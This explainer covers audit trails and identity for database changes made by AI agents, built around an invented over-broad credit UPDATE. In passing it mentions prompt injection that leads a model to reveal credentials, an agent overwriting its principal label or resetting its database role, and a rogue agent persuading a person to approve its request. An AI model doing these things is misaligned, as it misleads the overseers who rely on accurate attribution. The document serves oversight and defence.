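# Audit trails for database changes made by AI agents

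## Deciding what the audit trail must answer

An audit trail, or audit log, is a chronological record of actions in a computer system that people can use to work out what happened and who was responsible. Banks, hospitals and listed companies have long kept them for their databases, often because a law or industry standard requires it. The recorded actor is usually a person who logged in, or a program whose commands a programmer wrote in advance.

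AI agents fit neither description. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which may include one that sends commands to a database. The model composes these commands during each run, so two runs of the same agent can change different data, and quite possibly nobody reads the commands before they take effect. If a customer's balance turns out to be wrong a month later, the organisation may have to show which output of which model led to the change, and on whose authority the agent acted.

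*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the term "audit trail", but for a record of the model's own history, covering data versions, evaluations, approvals and waivers from training through deployment. Such a trail can help establish who approved a model for customer support. It doesn't record what the model did to a customer's balance on a particular morning, which a database audit trail must do.

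### From one request to 412 changed rows

In an invented example, Dana works in customer support at an online shop. Deliveries to 37 customers arrived late, and she asks an agent to credit each of them 10 euros. The agent writes a command that selects every customer in a region, and the database credits 412 people. All 37 live in that region, so they get their money, but 375 others do too, which costs the shop an extra 3,750 euros.

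Several steps lie between Dana's message and the changed balances, and different software handles them. The message goes to the harness, the program that runs the agent. The harness opens a run, r-17, which covers all the work from the request to the final answer. The harness then sends the message to a language model, together with instructions and a list of available tools. A model call is one request to the model and the output it returns, and a run usually contains several. For example, the agent might first look up the table's columns, then read some customer records, then write. The model call that matters here, m-204, returns a request for a tool call, t-88, with SQL (the standard language for database commands) as the argument.

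The model reaches the database only through the harness, which reads the tool call, takes a database connection under some login and sends the SQL. Each SQL command is called a statement, and this one is an UPDATE. The database executes it inside transaction 90211, a group of statements that the database applies completely or not at all, producing 412 row changes. Asking to see "the query" causes confusion because people use the word for both the request to the model and the resulting SQL, which are recorded in different logs.

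| Layer | In the invented example | Usual log | Who writes it | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Dana's message | Ticket or chat history | The support application | Everything the agent did next |
| Model call | m-204, in run r-17 | Agent trace | The harness, or a monitoring library inside it | Any effect on the database |
| Tool call | t-88 | Agent trace | The harness or the tool's own server | The transaction number and the affected rows |
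| Statement | One UPDATE | Statement log | The database server | The model call, the person, the rows |
| Transaction | 90211 | Transaction log | The database server | The request behind it |
| Row changes | 412 customers | Change events | A program that reads the transaction log | The person, and usually the statement |

The upper layers can leave a detailed record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, uses "agent trace" for the artifacts of a run: instructions, tool calls, tool outputs, messages between agents, and final responses. For tools, a trace can include the arguments, the permissions and any errors. So a good trace of r-17 would contain the exact text of the UPDATE, and probably the database's reply that it had updated 412 rows, but not a list of those rows.

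By default, PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, would not record the text of Dana's UPDATE in its server log. Its documentation gives "none" as the default for the setting that selects which statements to log. Also by default, each log line begins with only a time stamp and a process number. An administrator can turn on logging for all statements that modify data and add the user name, application name and transaction number to each line. But none of the log's listed fields holds a row's values before and after a change.

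An extension called pgAudit writes more detailed entries to the same log. It exists partly because the text a client sends may differ from the command the server runs. Its documentation gives a deliberately obscure example, in which a block of code assembles the table name "important_table" from two fragments. The standard log contains only the block, so a search for the table's name finds nothing. pgAudit adds a second entry with the finished CREATE TABLE command. The same problem arises when an agent calls a function stored in the database, because the harness's trace would show the call but not the commands inside the function. But pgAudit, too, logs nothing until an administrator chooses which classes of statement to cover, and logging the number of affected rows is a separate option that is off by default.

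A database records row changes sequentially in its transaction log, which it uses to recover from crashes and copy data to other servers. PostgreSQL's log describes changes at the level of storage. PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding Concepts* explains how a suitably configured server can translate those entries into a readable stream of changed rows. Somebody has to set this up beforehand because databases discard old transaction logs they no longer need.

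### The same row in three kinds of record

Customer 5107, also invented, lives in the region that the agent selected. She received 10 euros even though her parcel came on time. An audit log, a change data capture system and a provenance record would each treat her row differently.

Suppose that the shop has pgAudit switched on for writes, with table names included, and that the agent logs in as `app_service`, an account that it shares with the web shop and a nightly billing job. The audit log then contains this line:

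```
2026-09-14 10:42:07.318 UTC [48211] app_service@shop LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,7,1,WRITE,UPDATE,TABLE,public.customers,UPDATE customers SET credit_eur = credit_eur + 10 WHERE region = 'north',<not logged>
```

The log line gives the time, server process, login and database. It also identifies the command as the seventh statement of its session and a write to the customers table, and includes the statement's full text. The last field is for parameters, which the shop has not chosen to log. This one line covers all 412 rows, and customer 5107 appears nowhere in it. Querying with the same condition today would recover the list of affected customers only if no customer had moved into or out of the region since. The line also shows only that the server received the statement. It would still be there if the transaction had later failed and the database had rolled it back.

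Change data capture means reading row changes out of a database as they happen, usually from the transaction log. Microsoft's SQL Server copies them into special change tables. Debezium, which Red Hat describes as a distributed platform for capturing row-level changes, sends them as a stream of events to other programs. It produces one event per changed row, and only for transactions that the database has committed, meaning made final. The event for customer 5107, shortened, would look like this:

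```
{
  "before": {"id": 5107, "region": "north", "credit_eur": 0},
  "after":  {"id": 5107, "region": "north", "credit_eur": 10},
  "source": {"db": "shop", "table": "customers", "txId": 90211},
  "op": "u"
}
```

The change event includes the customer, her old and new balances and the transaction number, but not the login or the statement. Even the old balance may be missing, because update events carry no previous values for ordinary columns by default, according to Red Hat's *Debezium connector for PostgreSQL*. An administrator must enable them for each table. The Debezium project's blog compares the event stream to an audit log but notes that it doesn't answer "why, when and by whom was the data changed?" Morling's *Change Data Streaming Patterns With Debezium & Apache Flink* also lists the business user among the missing metadata. However, Red Hat's *Debezium User Guide* notes that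 some databases can attach the query that caused the change to the event, depending on their capabilities and configuration.

Provenance is a record of the earlier data and operations that produced a piece of data. The standard model comes from the World Wide Web Consortium. Wang and colleagues summarise it as describing entities (pieces of data), activities that use and generate them, and agents. In this model, an agent is any responsible party, not just an AI. For customer 5107, the record would run backwards from the balance of 10 euros. Transaction 90211 generated the balance by executing an UPDATE, tool call t-88 supplied the UPDATE, model call m-204 produced the tool call, and the inputs to m-204 included Dana's message.

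The audit log and the change events record what happened. Provenance consists of the links between the recorded events, and those links need their own evidence. Wang and colleagues deliberately don't treat one step following another as a link, because unrelated events can happen close together. In Dana's case, the harness's trace might show t-88 at 10:42:07 and the server log might show an UPDATE at the same second. The matching times suggest that t-88 caused the UPDATE, but the web shop writes under the same login all day and could have made the change instead.

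They also sort links by origin. The harness or another part of the running system emits "instrumented" links as the work happens. "Inferred" links are judgements that a person or a model makes later. "Declared" links, the weakest, come from the agent's own account of what it did. If Dana asks the agent the next day which of its actions credited customer 5107, even a confident answer is only a declared link.

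### Five questions about one balance

Somebody investigating the credit to customer 5107 needs the trail to settle these questions:

1. What changed?
2. Which statement changed it?
3. Which model call produced the statement?
4. Who authorised the change?
5. Is anything missing from the record?

The pgAudit line answers the second question fairly well if the investigator already knows that customer 5107 was in the north region at 10:42. For the first question, it gives only a table and a condition, so the investigator has to get the rows from the change events. To match the line to those events, the investigator needs a value that both contain. The transaction number is the obvious choice, but the line above lacks it because the shop never added it to the log line prefix. Even when an administrator has added it, the server prints 0 for a transaction that has no number yet.

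The line doesn't answer the third question. It doesn't even show that a language model was involved, since the billing job could have sent the same UPDATE. The harness's trace contains m-204 and t-88, and the database has transaction 90211, but neither has the other's identifiers. flashdba's *The Audit Trail Was Your Ground Truth. It Isn't Anymore* (2026), an essay from a database blog, describes the two sets of records as belonging to different teams and "joined, if at all, by convention rather than infrastructure".

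That separation also hides the mistake. Dana's message mentions 37 customers, but the database changed 412 rows. It executed the statement correctly and reported no error. Neither record looks wrong by itself. An investigator can see the discrepancy only by comparing the request with the row changes, which requires knowing that the two are connected.

The same essay opens with a hypothetical case that illustrates the fourth question. A regulator asks why a customer's account tier and credit limit changed, and who was responsible. The database administrator finds an orderly log of three updates in one transaction, with times to the second and the values before and after. All three ran under a service account that an agent had inherited. The account can't be traced to a person, and Dana's log line has the same defect. flashdba adds that the reasons for the change are also lost, though that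 depends on what the harness stored.

Putting a name in the log would solve only part of this. Dana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acted, and a trail that led from customer 5107 to her would be much more useful than one that led only to `app_service`. But she asked for 37 credits, and whether she authorised the other 375 depends on what she approved and what the shop allowed the agent to do without approval. The trail must therefore record the content and limits of her permission as well as her name. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes an audit log for the monitoring company's own AI agents that attributes an action to the agent that performed it and, "when applicable", to the user who authorised it. The log covers actions inside Datadog's product, not rows in a customer's database. The qualifier "when applicable" matters because some agents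 start work on their own, with no user behind them at that moment.

The fifth question is awkward because a missing entry is easy to overlook. An administrator may never have switched the logging on. According to the pgAudit project, its extension cannot reliably audit superusers, the accounts with unrestricted rights, so an agent with such an account could make changes that are not logged. The Debezium blog describes a design in which an application stores the user's name with each change, but acknowledges that maintenance and migration scripts run directly on the database bypass it. Someone may also have edited the record afterwards. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence or signing in the published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. Without such protections, a reader has to trust that whoever holds the trace has not altered it.

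Some gaps are easy to detect. Debezium can emit an event at the end of each transaction with the number of row events it contained, so if that count is 412 and only 409 events were stored, three are missing. Finding a tool call that the harness never logged is harder. It requires comparing the agent's trace with the server's log, which a different system writes, and looking for an UPDATE that appears only in the server's log. At Dana's shop, this search wouldn't reliably reveal unlogged tool calls, because an unmatched UPDATE under `app_service` could just as easily have come from the billing job.

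## Giving the agent an identity the database can log

Before the harness can send Dana's UPDATE, it must use a login to open a connection to the database. The server checks the login's password or certificate once, when the connection opens. In the invented example, the login is `app_service`, which the agent shares with the web shop and the billing job.

This usually happens for convenience. Opening a connection takes time and memory, so many applications keep a pool of connections that are already logged in. A program borrows one for a transaction, then returns it. If the shop's three programs share a pool, a single connection might carry a web order at 10:41, Dana's credits at 10:42 and an invoice at 10:43, all with the same login and server process number.

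Agents also tend to inherit credentials. A developer who adds an agent to an existing application can reuse the connection details in the application's configuration, which is faster than asking an administrator for a separate account. The agent then has whatever rights the application has.

Static keys, which are passwords or API keys that stay valid until somebody replaces them, make such sharing easy because anyone with a copy can use them. They are common in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and it often holds the credentials for the services they connect to. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), MCP added OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access through tokens, in March 2025, but some of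 those services don't support it, so many tools still ask users for a long-term key.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 53% of servers rely on static keys or access tokens and only 8.5% use OAuth. The sample was roughly 3,600 servers, although the headline gives 5,200. Skverer's team at the security firm Astrix had a language model classify the README files (the introductory documentation) of 5,205 code repositories, and about 30% turned out not to be real MCP servers. The model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. If all of those used static keys, the static share would be about 79%, and if all of them used OAuth, the OAuth share would still be only 35%.

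The ranking looks reliable, but the exact percentages don't. A README describes how the author expects people to run a server, and companies may run it differently. The sample favours popular repositories, and Astrix released a tool for the problem alongside the study. The classification also had no category for a database user name and password, which an early sample server for PostgreSQL used, so the study gives little information about database logins. A static password that only one agent holds would identify that agent well enough, as long as it hasn't leaked.

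### Authenticated and asserted names

An authenticated identity is one the server has checked against evidence, such as a password, certificate or signed token. An asserted identity is a name the client supplied and the server stored unchecked. Both can appear in the same log line and look equally reliable. In PostgreSQL, for example, the user name comes from the login, but the application name beside it is whatever text the client sent. Both the harness and the billing job can set it to `support-agent`.

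Authentication has limits of its own, since it proves only that the sender held a credential. Five common arrangements would give an investigator different amounts of proof about Dana's UPDATE:

| Arrangement | What the database log would prove | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | A holder of the `app_service` password opened the connection | Nothing new to build | The agent and the billing job look the same |
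| One database role per agent | A holder of the support agent's credential opened it | A separate pool for each agent | Dana's name is missing, and all runs look alike |
| Short-lived credential per run | A holder of the credential for r-17 opened it, if the login name identifies the run | A service that issues credentials and records who received them | A connection outlives its run |
| Shared pool with a session label | A holder of the `app_service` password opened it; Dana's name is only asserted | A little code around each transaction | The label is stale, or the agent overwrites it |
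| Delegated token | An authorisation server issued a token for Dana and the agent, if the database keeps both names | An authorisation server, and a database that accepts tokens | The token never reaches the database |

Giving the support agent its own role (PostgreSQL's term for an account) is probably the best improvement for the effort, because it separates the agent from the billing job and lets an administrator restrict what the agent may change. But each pooled connection belongs to one login, so 20 agents with their own roles and five idle connections each would use up the 100 connections that PostgreSQL typically allows by default.

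Some teams work around this by logging in every pooled connection under one account and switching to the agent's role with the SET ROLE command. PostgreSQL then checks permissions against that role, but the user name in the log line is still the pool's login. An agent that can send any SQL can also send RESET ROLE, which restores the login's own rights.

Credentials issued for a single run can identify that run in the log if each run gets its own login name. Suppose a credential service creates the role `agent_r17` when Dana's run, r-17, starts. Every log line under that name then belongs to r-17, and the service's records connect r-17 to Dana. If the service only issues a new password for the permanent role `support_agent`, a stolen password becomes useless sooner, but the log still shows the same login name for every run.

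In PostgreSQL, a role's expiry date applies to its password and doesn't close connections that are already open. If the harness returns the connection for `agent_r17` to a pool, a later run could write under the earlier run's name. The harness therefore has to close the connection when the run ends. Somebody also has to remove the old roles while keeping the records of what their names refer to.

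### Who sets the label

A session label keeps the shared pool and adds a name to it. The harness borrows a connection, stores Dana's name in a session variable and sends the agent's statement. A trigger, which is code that the database runs on each change, can then copy the name into an audit table. In PostgreSQL, the harness would send this at the start of the transaction:

```
SET LOCAL app.principal = 'dana';
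```

Without the word LOCAL, the value can stay on the connection after the transaction ends, so the next program to borrow that connection might write under Dana's name.

The larger weakness is that an agent allowed to write its own SQL can send the same command. If the model puts `SET LOCAL app.principal = 'erik'` before its UPDATE, the trigger records Erik, another fictional employee. This might happen without an attack if the model copies the line from an example in the shop's own code. PostgreSQL has no option to make ordinary custom settings read-only, which would prevent this.

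In SQL Server, the harness can lock the agent's label by setting it through `sp_set_session_context` with the read-only flag. Microsoft's documentation states that nobody can then change the value on that logical connection. Any user may set a value for their own session, so the harness must set and lock the label before it sends any SQL from the model.

Oracle offers several mechanisms, some stricter than others. Any session can set the client identifier, so it is no safer than PostgreSQL's variable. An application context is stricter because only a package (a bundle of stored code) the administrator has designated can write to it. But if the agent's account is allowed to call that package, and the package accepts any name as an argument, the agent can still choose the name.

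Oracle's proxy authentication puts the two names in the login. An administrator allows `app_service` to connect on behalf of the database user `dana`, and the audit trail can then record both accounts. Oracle checks the password of `app_service` and its permission to act for Dana, but it doesn't check that Dana is there unless the administrator also requires her credentials. Without that requirement, the program using `app_service` could open a session in her name while she is on holiday. Each user also needs a database account, which is realistic for 40 support staff but much less so for a million shoppers.

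In each of these systems, the label is only as reliable as the program that sets it. The harness or the MCP server should take Dana's name from her authenticated session in the support application. If the tool instead has a "user" argument that the model fills in, the log records whatever name the model supplied. A tool that offers one fixed operation, such as crediting a given customer by a given amount, also avoids the problem of free-form SQL, because the model can't send a SET command. However, the agent can then perform only the operations that someone has built.

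### Tokens that name two parties

OAuth can put both names into a single signed object. RFC 8693, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, defines how a program can exchange one token for another. In Dana's case the harness would send the authorisation server two tokens, one representing Dana and one representing the agent. If the server's policy allows the combination, it returns a new token with contents like these:

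```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {"sub": "support-agent"},
  "aud": "shop-database",
  "scope": "credit:write",
  "exp": 1789383000
}
```

The "sub" claim names the subject, Dana, and the "act" claim names the party acting for her. The token is valid only for the shop's database and expires at 10:50 that morning. RFC 8693 calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token names only Dana and the recipient can't tell that anyone else is involved. An impersonation token would make the 412 credits look like Dana's own work in the audit trail.

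If the support agent passes the job to a second agent, the "act" claims can nest, with the current actor outermost and earlier ones inside. Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors are for information only, and the recipient must not base access decisions on them. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens assume a single trust domain and few delegation steps, so they express authority poorly when it passes through several agents in different organisations.

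This arrangement is weakest at the last step, from the token to the database log. PostgreSQL has accepted OAuth tokens at login since version 18, and SQL Server and Oracle accept tokens from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. But PostgreSQL leaves the checking to a module that the administrator installs, and the module returns one identity for the connection. If that identity is "dana", the log doesn't show the agent. The module could return a name that combines the two, but somebody would have to design that. PostgreSQL also checks the token only when the connection opens, so a shared connection pool would again mix up several people's work.

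*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) instead proposes binding the agent to its owner before any task begins, using a "dual-identity credential" that contains the identifiers and public keys of both. The owner can sign the agent's request on a local machine, a gateway can review requests from many agents, or the server that issues identities can contact the owner separately. Each route has a weakness. For example, a rogue agent might persuade a person to sign, and an attacker who takes over the gateway could forge approvals for every agent behind it.

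The paper's definition of an owner includes an automated policy engine, so an owner's signature doesn't show that a person looked at anything. The signature also covers only the issuing of the credential, not the changes the agent later makes with it. Dana could have signed for her agent in January, and the signature would still be valid on the September morning when the agent credited the wrong customers.

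### Two products that record both names

Datadog's audit log stores the agent's details in the fields that normally describe the user, and the person's details in a second set called "delegator". Searching only the user fields for a person's ID would miss everything an agent did for them, so Datadog recommends searching both sets. The log also has a mode field, where "interactive" means that a user was present and approved the action, and "autonomous" means that a system trigger started the agent with no user involved.

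Actions from the full page of Datadog's chat agent carry the new fields, but actions from its inline panel don't yet. Actions by agents that customers build themselves or buy elsewhere look like ordinary use of an API key.

GitLab, a platform for software development, also lists the agent as the main author. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, agent sessions run under a "composite identity" by default. Each event lists a service account as its author, with separate fields for the ID, name and username of the person who started the session. If the session uses the person's own token instead, the event lists only that person as the author. The feature is in beta, and an administrator has to turn on event storage.

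These companies control both the agent and the log, which makes double attribution much easier. Dana's shop could approximate it by combining two of the arrangements above: the agent would log in as `support_agent`, and the harness would set Dana's name as a label. In SQL Server, the harness could also lock the label. The log would then record an authenticated identity for the agent and an asserted one for the person. That is weaker than a token for both, but an investigator could still use it to answer most of the questions they need to ask about customer 5107.

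### Agents as workloads

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a project based on treating agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation under shared credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST has since seen people "oversharing their credentials" with agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. When an agent uses a person's credentials, the log records only the person.

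The most developed proposal at the IETF is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It combines existing standards into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from inside the project, describes the problem as an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. In AIMS, an agent is a workload, a running piece of software that needs its own identity, as a web service does.

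Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of that identity, and receives expiring credentials at runtime. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they don't convey an identity. The language model must never have access to the credentials, since instructions hidden in text it reads could lead it to reveal them. When an agent acts for somebody, its access token identifies the agent in the "client_id" claim and the person in "sub". Even after someone clicks "approve" in a chat window, the agent still needs a matching grant from the authorisation server. Their draft also sets minimum contents for audit events.

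According to the IETF notes, the draft had broad support at the working group's July 2026 meeting, but one participant objected that it conflates definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. That doubt matters in practice when one program hosts many agents, because a single workload identity could then cover all of them. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for such platforms and gives each agent an identifier that the platform may never reassign. Without that rule, a log entry from March could appear to belong to an agent created in August. Another speaker at the July meeting described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent coordinating them, so every request seems to come from the coordinator.

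The working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By September 2026, the IETF's page for it listed it as replaced by a working-group version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which is a shared work in progress and not yet a standard. Many drafts address agents and delegation. According to minutes from the IETF (2026) OAuth group, a participant asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a count and got 32 in six months. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was still a recurring theme at the IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco, which included a session on tracing delegation.

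For a database, the most important limit of AIMS is that it doesn't require the tool to pass on the agent's identity. Kasselman and colleagues advise tools not to forward the token they receive from the agent, and to exchange it for a new one if the service behind them uses OAuth. But they also allow other ways of controlling access to that service. The shop's MCP server could therefore check a valid token for Dana and her agent, borrow a connection from the pool, and write all 412 credits as `app_service`.

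## Choosing the fields of an audit record

Even a login used by only one agent wouldn't show an investigator which model call produced Dana's UPDATE. For that, the shop needs a record of each tool call that combines details from the harness, the MCP server and the database.

The table below shows such a record for t-88, with invented values. In this example, the shop lets agents credit up to 20 euros per customer without approval.

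| Field | Value for t-88 | Question it answers | When known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | `support-agent`, 4.2.0 | Which software acted? | Before execution |
| Principal | `dana` | On whose behalf? | Before |
| Run | r-17 | As part of which piece of work? | Before |
| Model and settings | `example-model-2026-08-01`, temperature 0.2 | Which model wrote the statement, and how had the harness configured it? | Before |
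| Instructions and tool schema | Instructions v12, `run_sql` schema v3 | What had the model read about its job and its tool? | Before |
| Model call and tool call | m-204, t-88 | Which output led to the statement? | Before |
| Statement and parameters | `UPDATE customers SET credit_eur = credit_eur + 10 WHERE region = 'north'`, no separate parameters | What exactly did the database receive? | Before |
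| Target | Database `shop`, production, login `app_service` | Where did the change happen? | Before |
| Policy verdict | Allowed, credit rule v3 | Did the shop's rules permit it? | Before |
| Approval reference | None required | Did a person approve it? | Before |
| Transaction | 90211 | Which row changes belong to it? | After |
| Rows affected | 412 | How large was the change? | After |
| Outcome | Committed | Did the change take effect? | After |
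| Writer | `shop-mcp` | Which component wrote this record? | Both |

A model name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next month, so the record should contain the exact version that answered. The temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The tool schema is the description of the tool that the harness sends to the model. If version 3 of the `run_sql` schema used a region filter as its example, that could help explain the mistake, but only if the shop can still look up version 3.

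The record should include the statement's parameters, because programs often send SQL with placeholders, such as `WHERE region = $1`, and supply "north" separately. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes covering an action from being able to recover it. In its example, a log that notes a database call but omits the arguments and the returned data covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct what happened. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log holds. For example, if the shop forbids agents to change more than 50 customers in one statement, an auditor couldn't check that rule from these records without the "rows affected" field.

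That field would also show the mismatch with Dana's request. PostgreSQL already returns the count to the program that sent the UPDATE, so the shop only has to store it.

The outcome field needs a value for "unknown". If the connection drops just after the MCP server sends the commit command, the server can't tell whether the database received it. Recording a failure at that point could be wrong, because the database may have committed the change.

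Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. For t-88, the MCP server wrote the record. It received the SQL directly, but it got the agent's version, the model name and the identifier m-204 from the harness. Those values remain unverified even if the server signs the whole record. A cautious design would therefore record where each value came from, as well as what wrote the record.

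### Four published formats

A company could copy its field list from one of four published proposals. Three are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless somebody updates them. The fourth comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, offers the most detailed format. It has 12 mandatory fields. They cover the record's own identifier, the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type and details of the action, the outcome, and how thoroughly somebody has verified the agent's identity. Another field gives the record's timing relative to the action, and the last two link it to the previous record. A shortened version for t-88, with invented values, might look like this:

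```
{
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T10:42:07.318Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:support-agent.shop.example",
  "agent_version": "4.2.0",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "run_sql",
    "parameters_hash": "5c1e09d7..."
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "record_phase": "post_execution"
}
```

Sharif's audit record omits the UPDATE statement itself. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs and replaces the tool's parameters with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their text. An investigator who already has the SQL can check it against the hash, but can't recover the SQL from the hash. A company that wants the text must keep it in a separate system linked to the record.

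The format also makes the model identifier optional and has no field for the principal, both of which matter in Dana's case. It can record a person who intervenes in an action, but not a person who requests one, as Dana did.

Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, which means that no IETF working group has adopted it. The version of 19 August 2026 expires on 19 February 2027. Its "Standards Track" label refers to the status Sharif intends for it. Its list of related standards also needs checking, because it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes, whereas Zhao cites ISO's project record, which lists it as a standard on AI system logging at the final-draft stage.

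AIMS, the working-group draft from the previous section, has more institutional support. In the July 2026 text, Kasselman and colleagues require audit events to record at least seven things:

- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system it acts for, when there is one
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the authorisation decision
- the time and an identifier for matching records
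- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

Unlike Sharif's list, this one includes the person the agent acts for, in this case Dana, but it doesn't require the action's arguments. Zhao points out the same gap in the working group's September version, giving an email's recipient as an example of a missing argument. For t-88, the shop could meet the minimum by recording that the support agent, acting for Dana, asked to run SQL on the shop database at 10:42 and got permission. The entry would be the same if the agent had run a correct UPDATE for 37 customers.

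*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a companion to AIMS that would partly close the gap. Each authorised action would produce a signed record tied cryptographically to the exact bytes of the request, so a different UPDATE later presented as the authorised one would not match the record. This is also an individual draft, dated 14 May 2026.

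*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides the information among four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts and approvals, action records hold what the agent did, delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and authorisation transition records show how permissions changed. Dana's message would go in an interaction record, and the action record for t-88 would point to it. An investigator could then find the number 37 without guessing which conversation led to the UPDATE.

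An individual draft of 7 September 2026, which isn't intended to become a standard, recommends that action records come from the point where the action takes effect. For t-88, that would be the MCP server or the database. The draft's sample action record includes the agent, the user, the target service and the operation, "create_event", but not the details of the event. Its field names are placeholders.

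OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are better at describing the model call. They have separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered, and they also cover the tool call's identifier and settings such as temperature. Prompts, outputs and tool arguments are opt-in because they may contain personal data. The project still labelled these conventions "in development" at the end of 2025, so field names could change between versions.

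Engineers mostly use such traces to find slow or failing requests, for which a sample is often enough. For an audit trail, the shop would have to make sure that its tracing system keeps every run that writes to the database. Kühlewind and Birkholz also note that existing methods for passing trace identifiers between systems would need extensions for identity, delegation and authorisation.

| | Agent Audit Trail | AIMS minimum | Auditing Architecture, sample action record | OpenTelemetry, generative AI |
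|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Individual draft | Working-group draft | Individual draft | In development (end of 2025) |
| Principal | No field | Yes, when present | Yes | No dedicated field |
| Model | Optional | No | No | Yes |
| Action's arguments | Hash only | No | No | Opt-in |
| Authorisation | Separate decision record | Decision | Scope and expiry | No dedicated field |
| Rows affected | No | No | No | No |

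None of the four has a field for the number of affected rows, probably because they cover all kinds of agent actions. The shop could reasonably start with the AIMS list, add the model fields from OpenTelemetry, and define its own fields for the statement, transaction and row count.

### A record before the write and another after it

Suppose the shop writes one record for t-88, after the UPDATE has finished, with the policy verdict "allowed". This record doesn't show that the MCP server checked the rule before it ran the SQL. The server might have looked up the rule afterwards, or filled in "allowed" for every successful call.

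A record stored before the statement runs can show that the check came first. Sharif added the mandatory "record_phase" field for this reason, after people who had implemented the draft's first version pointed out the problem. When an agent's request is denied or passed to a person, that decision must now be recorded before execution. For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, every database write needs a record of the authorisation decision beforehand and a second record of the outcome afterwards. Crediting customers for late parcels is probably not a high-risk use, so a single record afterwards would still satisfy the draft.

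The shop should write both records anyway. The first can't contain the transaction's outcome or the number 412, because it is written before the database does anything. Having both also makes interruptions visible. If the MCP server crashes at 10:42:07, the first record has no matching second record, so an administrator knows to check whether the credits went through. With only the later record, this log would show no sign that the agent had tried to change anything.

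The MCP server has to store the first record outside the transaction it describes. If the server wrote the record to a table in the shop database as part of transaction 90211, a rollback would erase both the credits and the evidence of the attempt.

A denial also needs to be checked against the database's own logs. A record reading "denied" at 10:42:07 proves that the policy check rejected the request, but a faulty server might still have sent the SQL, and only the database's logs can show whether it did.

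In Sharif's format, the time stamp and "record_phase" fields don't prove that the first record was written first. The time stamp gives the time of the event, not the time of writing, and the writer of the record chooses the value of "record_phase". A server that wrote everything afterwards could label a record "pre_execution", which would break the format's rules, but no one could tell from the label alone. An independent time-stamping service can provide better evidence by signing the time at which it received a fingerprint of the record. Sharif estimates that this takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per record, depending on the network, compared with about 2 milliseconds for hashing and signing it locally.

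Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and keeps a signed record of each, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls. For 99% of calls, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. That is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds they give for a typical model call. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

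The timing result should carry over reasonably well to a shop like Dana's. The blocking results are weaker evidence, because some of the researchers also built Aegis, the attacks were hand-picked, and the listed examples of harmless calls include SELECT queries but no database writes. A statement like Dana's is also harder to judge than an attack, because its form isn't suspicious.

### Whether the reason for a change is lost

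flashdba argues that even a complete record of this kind would lack the most important thing. When a person changes a credit limit, the reasons exist outside the database, in emails, tickets and the person's memory, and a regulator can ask for them. An agent's reasoning, according to the essay, lasts for milliseconds, goes into no log and usually can't be reproduced. The essay concludes: "The why is gone."

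The claim that it goes into no log is too strong. The harness can store the output and the full input to m-204, including any customer records the agent has looked up. Many models also produce written reasoning before their answer, although some providers return only a summary. The essay includes no experiments or survey of what companies store, so it is best read as a warning about systems that keep only the database log.

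Stored inputs can help explain an agent's actions. Suppose the agent had read a note in the shop's ticket system saying "north region: deliveries late this week". An investigator who found that note in the input to m-204 would have a plausible explanation for the region filter, even if the model hadn't mentioned the note.

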